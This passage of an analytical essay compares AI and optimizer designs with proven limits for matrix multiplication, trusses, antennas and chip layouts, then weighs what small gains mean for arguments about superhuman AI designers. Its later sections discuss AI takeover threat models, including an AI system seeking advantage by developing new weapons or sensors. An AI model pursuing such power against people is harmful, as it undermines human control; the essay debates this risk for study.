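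The remaining uncertainty matters for large matrices only if the answer is exactly 21. Applied recursively, a scheme with 21 multiplications would improve the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.771, while one with 22 would give a slightly worse 2.814.

The bound is weaker for approximate schemes, whose error can be made as small as the user likes and which may need fewer multiplications than exact ones. *New lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the 3x3 determinant* (2019) proves that approximate schemes need at least 17 multiplications for 3×3 matrices, up from a bound of 14 in 1983. For 2×2 matrices, the minimum is seven even for approximate schemes.

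The known bounds are much looser for 4×4 matrices. A general formula from 2003 gives a minimum of 34 multiplications for schemes that work on blocks, while AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48. AlphaEvolve closed about 7% of the gap between the previous scheme's 49 multiplications and the bound. Up to 29% of the 48 multiplications might still be unnecessary, but the bound is probably too low, just as 19 was for 3×3.

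OpenAI's proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 rules out a lower exponent, but the number of multiplications used for matrices of practical size might still fall a lot. Maier reports that the proof also implies that n×n matrices need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 3, that minimum is only 6. For n = 4,096, it is 67 million, whereas full recursion with the 48-multiplication scheme takes 12.2 billion, about 180 times as many.

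Bounds like these are scarce because proving that no design can do better is usually much harder than finding a good one. Aaronson had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. AI may make bounds more common. The lower bound for 3×3 matrices modulo 2 rose four times in 2026, after 23 years at 19. For the step to 22, Rudich and Rousseau directed AI agents that wrote the search code and nearly all of a million-line Lean proof. A human auditor can skip the agents' part and has to read only about 1,000 lines.

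### Trusses and plates

In 1904, the Australian engineer Anthony Michell found a lower bound on the material in a truss, a structure made of straight bars. It takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the bars can safely carry a stress σ in tension or compression. A bar of length L that carries a force N then needs a volume of at least |N|L/σ. Now imagine a small movement of the whole space that leaves the supports in place and doesn't stretch or shorten any line by more than a fraction ε. The work done by the loads in this movement equals the sum over all bars of the force times the change in length, which is at most the sum of |N|Lε. Therefore

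volume of material ≥ work done by the loads / (σε)

Michell's bound holds for every possible truss, including those nobody has thought of. For example, suppose a load of 100,000 newtons pulls straight out from a wall at a point 2 meters from it, and the safe stress for steel is 200 million newtons per square meter. If everything stretches by a fraction ε, the load moves 2ε meters, so the bound is 200,000 / 200,000,000 cubic meters, or one liter of steel. A single straight bar uses exactly that much, so it is optimal. For more complicated loads, the best trusses are often fans of curved lines that would take infinitely many thin bars to build exactly. The bound also leaves out buckling and the weight of joints.

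Its most important assumption is that the structure consists of bars. To resist equal pulls in two perpendicular directions, a flat truss needs one set of bars for each direction. In a solid sheet, the same steel resists both pulls at once, so the sheet can carry the load with half as much material. With the same amount of material, the sheet is 2/(1 − ν) times as stiff as the truss, where ν measures how much a material narrows when stretched. For steel, with ν about 0.3, that is 2.9 times.

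Researchers had often tested topology optimization programs by checking whether they reproduced Michell's trusses. Ole Sigmund, Niels Aage and Erik Andreassen showed in *On the (Non-)Optimality of Michell Structures* (2016) that these trusses can be far from the stiffest designs. Letting the program use sheets and closed shells made structures up to 80% stiffer in their numerical examples. A design can therefore reach a proven limit for trusses and still be much less stiff than one that isn't restricted to bars.

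A coarse grid can accidentally impose the same restriction, because a program can't draw a wall thinner than one element. Aage, Andreassen and colleagues (2017) report in *Giga-Voxel Structural Optimization* that even the elements in their airliner wing were up to 8 mm across, thicker than many of the plates in a real wing. Nobody has a useful lower bound on the weight of such a wing, which must carry many different loads without buckling or cracking. The 2–5% saving therefore doesn't show whether airliner wings are close to the best possible.

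### Small antennas and optical devices

Antennas much smaller than a wavelength have a well-known physical limit, named after Lan Jen Chu, who derived it in 1948. A small antenna stores a lot of energy in the field around it compared with what it radiates, and this restricts it to a narrow range of frequencies. Engineers measure the ratio by a number Q, and the usable bandwidth, as a fraction of the operating frequency, is roughly 1/Q. For an antenna that fits inside a sphere of radius a and sends waves of length λ,

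Q ≥ 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka), where k = 2π/λ

If ka is 0.5, Q is at least 10, so the bandwidth is at most about 10%. Halving the antenna's size raises the minimum Q to 68 and cuts the maximum bandwidth to about 1.5%. Antennas made of wire wound over a sphere have reached a Q about 1.5 times the minimum. Flat antennas usually have a much higher Q because they fill little of the sphere that encloses them. The formula assumes that the antenna wastes no power and radiates with a single linear polarization. An antenna that turns half its power into heat can have twice the bandwidth, but this is rarely a worthwhile trade.

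The limit doesn't help us judge the evolved antenna on ST5, because it matters mainly for antennas less than about a third of a wavelength across, and ST5 allowed a space about four wavelengths wide. Conservation of energy limits coverage, as well as limiting efficiency to 100%. ST5 originally required a gain of at least 0 dB in the band from 40° to 80° from the vertical, which makes up 29.6% of all directions. An antenna that sent all its power evenly into that band would have a gain of 1/0.296, or 5.3 dB, and no antenna can guarantee more than that across the band. But a small antenna can't produce a beam with such sharp edges, so the best achievable value is lower by an unknown amount.

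Researchers have begun to compute a separate bound for each optical design problem. In an inverse design, the light must obey Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, at every point. To compute a bound, a second program enforces only some consequences of those equations, such as the balance of energy in each region. Every real device meets these weaker conditions, so none can beat the best score they allow. Researchers choose the conditions so that the search has no local optima to get trapped in, and a computer can find that score reliably.

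Guillermo Angeris, Jelena Vučković and Stephen Boyd applied a method of this kind to simulated two-dimensional resonators in *Computational Bounds for Photonic Design* (2019). Ordinary local searches often produced designs close to the bound. This is good evidence that poor local optima weren't a serious problem there, though they may be in other devices. A bound for a simulated device doesn't account for manufacturing, which Piggott and colleagues blame for their splitter's shortfall.

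### Chip layouts with a known answer

No one knows the shortest possible wiring for a real chip. Chin-Chih Chang, Jason Cong and Min Xie avoided this problem in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (2003) by making artificial circuits whose best layout they knew in advance:

1. They filled a grid with identical square cells.
2. They connected groups of cells that sat in compact blocks, such as two neighbors or a 2×2 square, so that each connection was as short as it could possibly be.
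3. They kept adding connections until the circuit had the same mix of two-cell, three-cell and larger connections as a real chip.
4. They gave the placement programs the list of connections without the positions.

The original layout must be optimal, because each connection is already as short as it could be if it were the only one. For example, when a connection joins four cells in a 2×2 square, the box around their centers has a half-perimeter of 2, but if the cells were in a row, it would be 3.

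Chang and colleagues tested three academic placers and one from Cadence on circuits with 10,000 to 2 million cells. On average, the programs used 1.46 to 2.38 times as much wire as the optimal layout, so a perfect placer would have used 32–58% less. The results also got 4–25% worse with each tenfold increase in circuit size. These were leading tools for a problem that companies had strong reasons to solve.

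But the artificial circuits may be misleading. All their connections are short in the best layout, while a real chip has some that must cross long distances, and shortening one often lengthens another. Placers built to handle those conflicts may do unusually badly when there are none. Conversely, a placer tuned for short connections could score almost perfectly on these circuits and do no better on a real chip. Adding long connections makes the circuits more realistic, but then the original layout may no longer be optimal. The tests also measure only wire length, and in the San Diego retest of AlphaChip, the layouts with the least wire often had slower clocks.

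For real circuits, researchers can at least show that a layout is not optimal. One way is to build a larger circuit from several copies of a smaller one. Placing the copies side by side gives a layout of known quality, so any placer that does worse has missed an improvement. Cheng and colleagues used this method to enlarge Google's public test circuit. A better layout from another program also shows that a layout is not optimal. The commercial placer's layouts used 20–22% less wire than AlphaChip's on the original and enlarged circuits, so AlphaChip's layouts had at least 25% more wire than the optimum.

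Annealing had also left room for improvement. Cheng and colleagues' newer version of it reached proxy costs up to 26% lower than their 2023 version, in the same running time and with a quarter of the computing resources. The search had therefore limited the earlier results at least as much as the circuits had.

### The gaps side by side

The table compares designs from this and earlier sections. A dash means no useful bound is known or the share can't be calculated. In the rows without a bound, a small gain could have either explanation. The 7% share for 4×4 matrices is a minimum, since a better bound would shrink the gap and raise the share.

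| Design and measure | Incumbent | Best found | Proven bound | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting network, 9 items, comparators | 25 | 25 | 25 | no gap |
| Sorting network, 11 items, comparators | 35 | 35 | 35 | no gap |
| Sorting 3 items, AlphaDev's types of instruction | 18 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| 2×2 matrices, multiplications | 7 | 7 | 7 | no gap |
| 3×3 matrices, integer coefficients | 23 | 23 | 23 | no gap |
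| 3×3 matrices, fractions allowed | 23 | 23 | 21 | 0% |
| 4×4 matrices, fractions allowed | 49 | 48 | 34 | 7% |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2.3713 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% |
| ST5 antenna pair, efficiency | 38% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| BlackParrot layout, 45 nm, wiring | 25.9 m | 23.1 m | – | – |
| NASA research wing, drag counts | 199.7 | 182.8 | – | – |
| Suspension-bridge girder, relative weight | 100 | 71.6 | – | – |
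| Airliner wing, relative weight | 100 | 95–98 | – | – |

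## What do these results say about superhuman designers?

Optimizers already try far more designs than any team of engineers could, yet on the most heavily refined designs they often gain only a few percent. It is tempting to conclude that a much more capable designer would gain little more. In steps, the argument is:

1. Optimizers search many more designs than people can.
2. On mature designs, they usually beat the incumbent by a few percent to some tens of percent.
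3. A much more capable designer would therefore gain little more on those designs.
4. So superior design ability gives only a limited advantage in mature fields.

The argument matters partly because some accounts of how AI could take control from people rely on AI being far better at designing technology. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists limited room for improvement among the gaps in such accounts. For example, if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, even a perfect designer could make them only about 5% better. Machines might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but could never make them twice as good. Grace also sees little room for improvement in tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and in weather forecasting, where chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Her guess about the room for improvement in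 the areas that matter is "a lot, but it isn't obvious".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that there is little room for improvement. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, as it did in chess. In many others, they think, unavoidable randomness limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. Their examples are forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, and they don't make the same claim about designing wings or chips. They also compare AI with people who use AI, not with unaided people. That comparison suits engineering because the people who designed the existing product usually had good software too.

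AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a limit probably exists but there is "no reason to place this at the human level". The best performer in a village of 100 usually loses to the best in a city of a million, and better tools keep raising the record. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at that of the best individual forecasters.

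Another of the group's reasons applies less well to engineering. The group argues that people are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters because evolution never selected them for accurate forecasts. But airlines and chip buyers have rewarded lighter wings and faster processors for decades, so a mature design is more likely to be near a limit than a human ability that evolution never selected for.

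### Searching within limits that people set

A program can try an enormous number of designs and still cover almost none of the possible ones. A flat antenna on a 10-by-10 grid has about 10³⁰ possible shapes, and a program that tested a billion per second for a year would test about one in 30 trillion of them. Which designs get tried matters more than how many. An engineer can rule out a whole family of shapes with one physical argument, without drawing any of them. In GE's bracket contest, the best human entry weighed little more than half as much as a bracket from optimization software.

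Within fixed rules, though, a strong search can find all the available improvement, as Lyu and colleagues' repeated searches for a low-drag wing seem to have done. Some sorting networks have been proven to use the fewest possible comparators, so no designer can reduce that number further.

But people chose those rules, and a more capable designer could change them. For example, a good aircraft propeller turns about 85% of the engine's shaft power into useful thrust power, so no refinement could increase that useful power by more than about 18%. At high speeds, the blade tips approach the speed of sound and efficiency drops. The jet engine, which first powered an aircraft in 1939, avoided this problem by replacing the propeller.

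A program that adjusted the twist and width of propeller blades could never have found the jet engine. Searching a wider range of designs might not have been enough. Early jets burned far more fuel than piston engines at ordinary speeds, so a program that scored designs on fuel use at those speeds would have rejected them. Someone first had to decide that flying much faster was worth the extra fuel.

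Language models have loosened this restriction but not removed it. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve mainly to find objects with good numerical properties, such as an inequality with a better constant, and the user still decides which properties count. Georgiev and colleagues stress that it is not a general-purpose solver.

Matrix multiplication shows how much more a new approach can achieve than refining an old one. Years of tuning the laser method had barely lowered the exponent before OpenAI's models reached its true value with a different method.

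The optimizers have also changed quickly, so it is risky to predict a future designer's gains from results in 2021 or 2025. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had "not really succeeded" on problems that require creativity and could not do any task that takes a person six months. By December, djbinder counted in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

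Those results go well beyond faster searches for examples. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of them (21%) as counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement, which no program can do just by testing cases. djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

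Skilled people had failed for decades to solve many of these problems, so the AI solutions are a serious objection to the claim that a better designer would gain little. They show that AI can outperform experts. But they are much weaker evidence of how much weight an airliner wing could still lose, because a list of open problems contains only things people have failed to do, and people already design wings well.

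A more capable mathematician also discovers limits. One of OpenAI's October results proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many such problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly better than a standard method delivers is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast algorithm can do it in every case. This fits one of Grace's categories of low headroom, tasks where better performance quickly becomes intractable. However, the limit applies to the worst cases, and the cases engineers meet may be much easier.

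### From proofs to products

Unlike a proof, which is finished once a computer has checked it, a product needs tests, a factory and often a certificate. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n samples, and the new one takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, by Aaronson's rough account. If that exponent is taken literally, the new method would save less than a trillionth of the steps for a billion samples, even with no extra overhead.

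Aaronson has little patience with people who dwell on this. He expects some of the ideas to find practical uses once mathematicians understand them, or once people leave that to AI models. He may well be right, but eventual usefulness is little evidence of how soon anyone could use the ideas to improve an engine or a wing.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the development of a physical product would speed up if the thinking were faster. Suppose an airliner takes eight years to develop, with three years of design and simulation followed by five of tooling, prototypes, flight tests and certification. An instantaneous designer would cut the total to five years, making development 1.6 times as fast. The gain could be larger if better designs failed fewer tests, or smaller if engineers already do much of the design work while the tests are running.

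Researchers disagree about how much a better designer could shorten the testing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly each round of testing could grow. AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, the delay came from how much data the systems needed, and future systems may need less. By the same reasoning, a designer that learned more from each prototype would need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for months-long fatigue tests and the flights that regulators require. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues more generally that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

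*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but rejects the inference that AI is like earlier technologies. Slow testing delays an improvement but doesn't make it smaller, so it is stronger evidence about when a superhuman designer would matter than about how much.

Software can skip most of these delays. Google put AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule into use across its data centers without building anything, and no regulator has to approve a faster kernel. AI companies can also apply such improvements to their own work first, and AI Futures Project expects the boldest users to set the pace of adoption. But some of the smallest measured gains are in software, where searches have often improved on the strongest baselines by less than 1%.

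### Weak baselines and missing failures

The gains on mature designs may be even smaller than they look, because researchers often compare a new method with a weak old one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research in a neighboring field to measure how common this is. That research uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems faster than standard methods do, and wing optimizers depend on fast solutions of such equations.

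McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. The first is that both methods have the same accuracy or the same running time. A standard solver can always run faster on a coarser grid. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter as many points and often allows time steps twice as long, so the run takes about an eighth of the time. Comparing a rough machine-learning solution with a needlessly precise standard one can therefore show a huge speedup even if the machine-learning method is no faster at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim note that even comparing a method with itself could show a large speedup if the two runs differ in accuracy. The second condition is that the standard method be efficient for the problem.

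They found 82 articles that compared speeds. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning won, 4 that it lost, and 2 a similar or mixed result. The table sorts the 76 by the strength of their baseline:

| Baseline | Articles | Largest speedup stated as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14 | 4–5 times |
| Possibly weak | 2 | 35 times |
| Weak | 60 | 1,000,000 times |

So 79% of the articles used a weak baseline. The true share may be higher, since McGreivy and Hakim didn't count a baseline as weak when they were unsure. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver.

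The 79% doesn't apply directly to antennas or chips. McGreivy and Hakim studied programs that solve equations, not programs that design things, and they mostly repeated well-known studies of simple cases. They also judged the baselines themselves. Still, baselines can mislead in the same way in design research. The compiler rule's gain, for example, nearly vanished when the rule was compared with Google's existing neural network.

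A separate problem is that researchers probably leave many disappointing results unpublished. Only 4 of 82 articles report that the new method was slower, and McGreivy and Hakim find evidence of this underreporting. Published gains would then come mostly from the attempts that worked. We would need to know how many attempts there were to estimate the typical gain, and developers seldom report that number.

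AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems are a useful exception. Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 of them. It matched the best known construction on about 75%, improved on it in about 20%, and did worse on the remaining 5% or so. Its success rate on matrix multiplication schemes was similar. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* later covered 67 problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that this later work rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

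The typical gain on these problems was therefore zero. Some of the matched constructions may already be the best possible, so this doesn't show that the search usually failed. Nobody knows how many of the problems had room for improvement, but if half did, AlphaEvolve improved 40% of those. The researchers also chose the problems, so the success rate might be different on problems someone else picked.

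In OpenAI's October release, the model produced results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues call the overall rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's 20%, because improving a numerical record is often much easier than settling a conjecture.

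A low success rate matters less to a company that can afford to try everything. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Suppose a manufacturer runs a search on each of a product's 100 parts, which all cost the same, and 20 of them become 5% cheaper. It keeps those 20 improvements and leaves the other parts alone, so the product becomes 1% cheaper, although an article about only the successful parts would accurately report savings of 5%.

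### What small gains add up to

Even if each gain is small, a designer that finds many of them may achieve a lot. Ten independent improvements of 3% multiply to

1.03¹⁰ = 1.344

or a gain of 34%. For costs, ten successive cuts of 3% leave 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 of the original, a reduction of about 26%.

This works only if each improvement makes the whole system 3% better. An aircraft's range is proportional to both its lift-to-drag ratio and its engines' fuel efficiency, so a 3% improvement in each gives 6.1% more range. But if ten parts each make up a tenth of a machine's weight and each becomes 3% lighter, the machine becomes only 3% lighter.

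AlphaEvolve's best-documented improvements at Google are a real but modest example of gains multiplying. Recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity and cutting training time by 1% would together allow about 1.7% more training on the same hardware, if both gains applied to the same work.

Repeated improvements to one design can also run out. If the first round gains 3% and each later round gains half as much as the one before, ten rounds yield about 6% in total, and further rounds add almost nothing. New cache policies seem to follow this pattern, since their margins over the previous best are shrinking.

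How quickly the gains shrink matters most when AI is used to improve AI development. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI Futures Project expects such a loop to become powerful within 2 to 10 years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. The 1% saving doesn't show which forecast is right, because the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

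In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central question and calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment. He argues from human evolution that the returns can be good. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans can do far more, so the extra brainpower doesn't seem to have had sharply diminishing returns.

Grace instead attributes human success largely to people sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. A Stone Age genius might still have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. On this view, a single designer somewhat cleverer than any human would add little to what a whole industry achieves. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could do much more, and companies already run thousands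 of copies of a model at once.

We can infer little from either explanation about how far a fixed design can improve. Humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees by solving new kinds of problems, not by perfecting one tool. That advantage is better evidence of what a designer could do by inventing something like the jet engine than of what it could do by tuning an existing design further.

### Close contests

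A small advantage can be worth a lot in competition. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $95 to make. If a better design cuts the cost by 3%, to $92.15, the profit rises 57%, from $5 to $7.85. The same saving could win a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. In warfare, a missile that is 3% slower than its target can't catch it from behind.

Grace lists competitive tasks among those with a lot of headroom, because the value of performing better depends on how well the opponent performs and doesn't level off. But she points out that if everyone invests in the same improvement, nobody ends up better off. A better designer could keep winning without creating much extra value for anyone else. Its owner's advantage would last until rivals copied the design or bought access to an equally good optimizer.

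Speed can turn small gains into a larger lead. Suppose two companies each normally improve a product by 3% a year, and one sustains 2.4 times that pace, the rate implied by OpenAI's account of its work with AMD. After five years it has made 12 years of progress, seven more than its rival, so its product is about 23% better. This is possible only if the design has room for 12 years of progress. If it can improve by only another 5%, the faster company reaches the limit within a year and the slower one catches up before the end of the second.

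Even a large lead in design might not give its owner much control over other things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important thing is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get most of their power from technology that others can use too. Grace adds that money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help, and that an AI system might start with less of these than its human competitors. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than average.

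Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that they disappear under a slightly different version of the argument for risk. Such a version is easy to find for headroom. An AI system seeking an advantage could work on a new kind of weapon or sensor, where few people have spent years on the same objective, instead of competing on airliner wings or sorting code. Gains in areas like that have often been much larger, though usually against weaker baselines.
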